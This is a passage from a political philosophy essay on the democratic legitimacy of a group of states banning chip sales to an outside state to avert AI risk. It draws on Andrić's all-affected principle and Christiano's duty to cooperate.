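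But that legislature might pass the ban only because the members would otherwise stop selling its country chips. The company would then lose the same business as before, and its country would be in the same position as Lazyland when Lazyland needed Bureaucracia's fuel. Replacing a rule for foreigners with an agreement therefore answers the foreigners' claim only if their government could reasonably have refused the agreement.

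Withdrawing a rule also does not satisfy every kind of claim. If the members repeal (b), foreign resellers no longer have a duty, but (a) still bars the members' firms from selling to the outside state. If that ban coerces the state, the members could lift it too, but a republican would still object that they could reimpose it at any time. Andrić notices a similar difficulty for one version of the all-affected principle, which gives people a vote if any decision a state could make might affect them. Under that version, a state cannot avoid claims to a vote even by making no laws.

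The members might refuse all three demands and still be justified. Andrić allows that other ideals can outweigh democracy, so a state may be right to legislate for foreigners who have no vote, although doing so still has what he calls "democratic costs". Christiano holds that states have a duty to cooperate in pursuing some especially important aims, including international security and preventing environmental catastrophe. Preventing an AI disaster would presumably qualify as a matter of security, if the danger is real. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) goes further, arguing that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not come from a free and fair agreement.

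However, the importance of the aim justifies leaving out the people a rule binds only if including them would put the aim at risk. If the nine members and the outside state decided by majority, one extra vote would rarely defeat a cap that the members wanted. If they decided by consensus, the outside state could block the cap, and the members would have a serious reason to keep that state out. They could instead let it in and change the voting rule.
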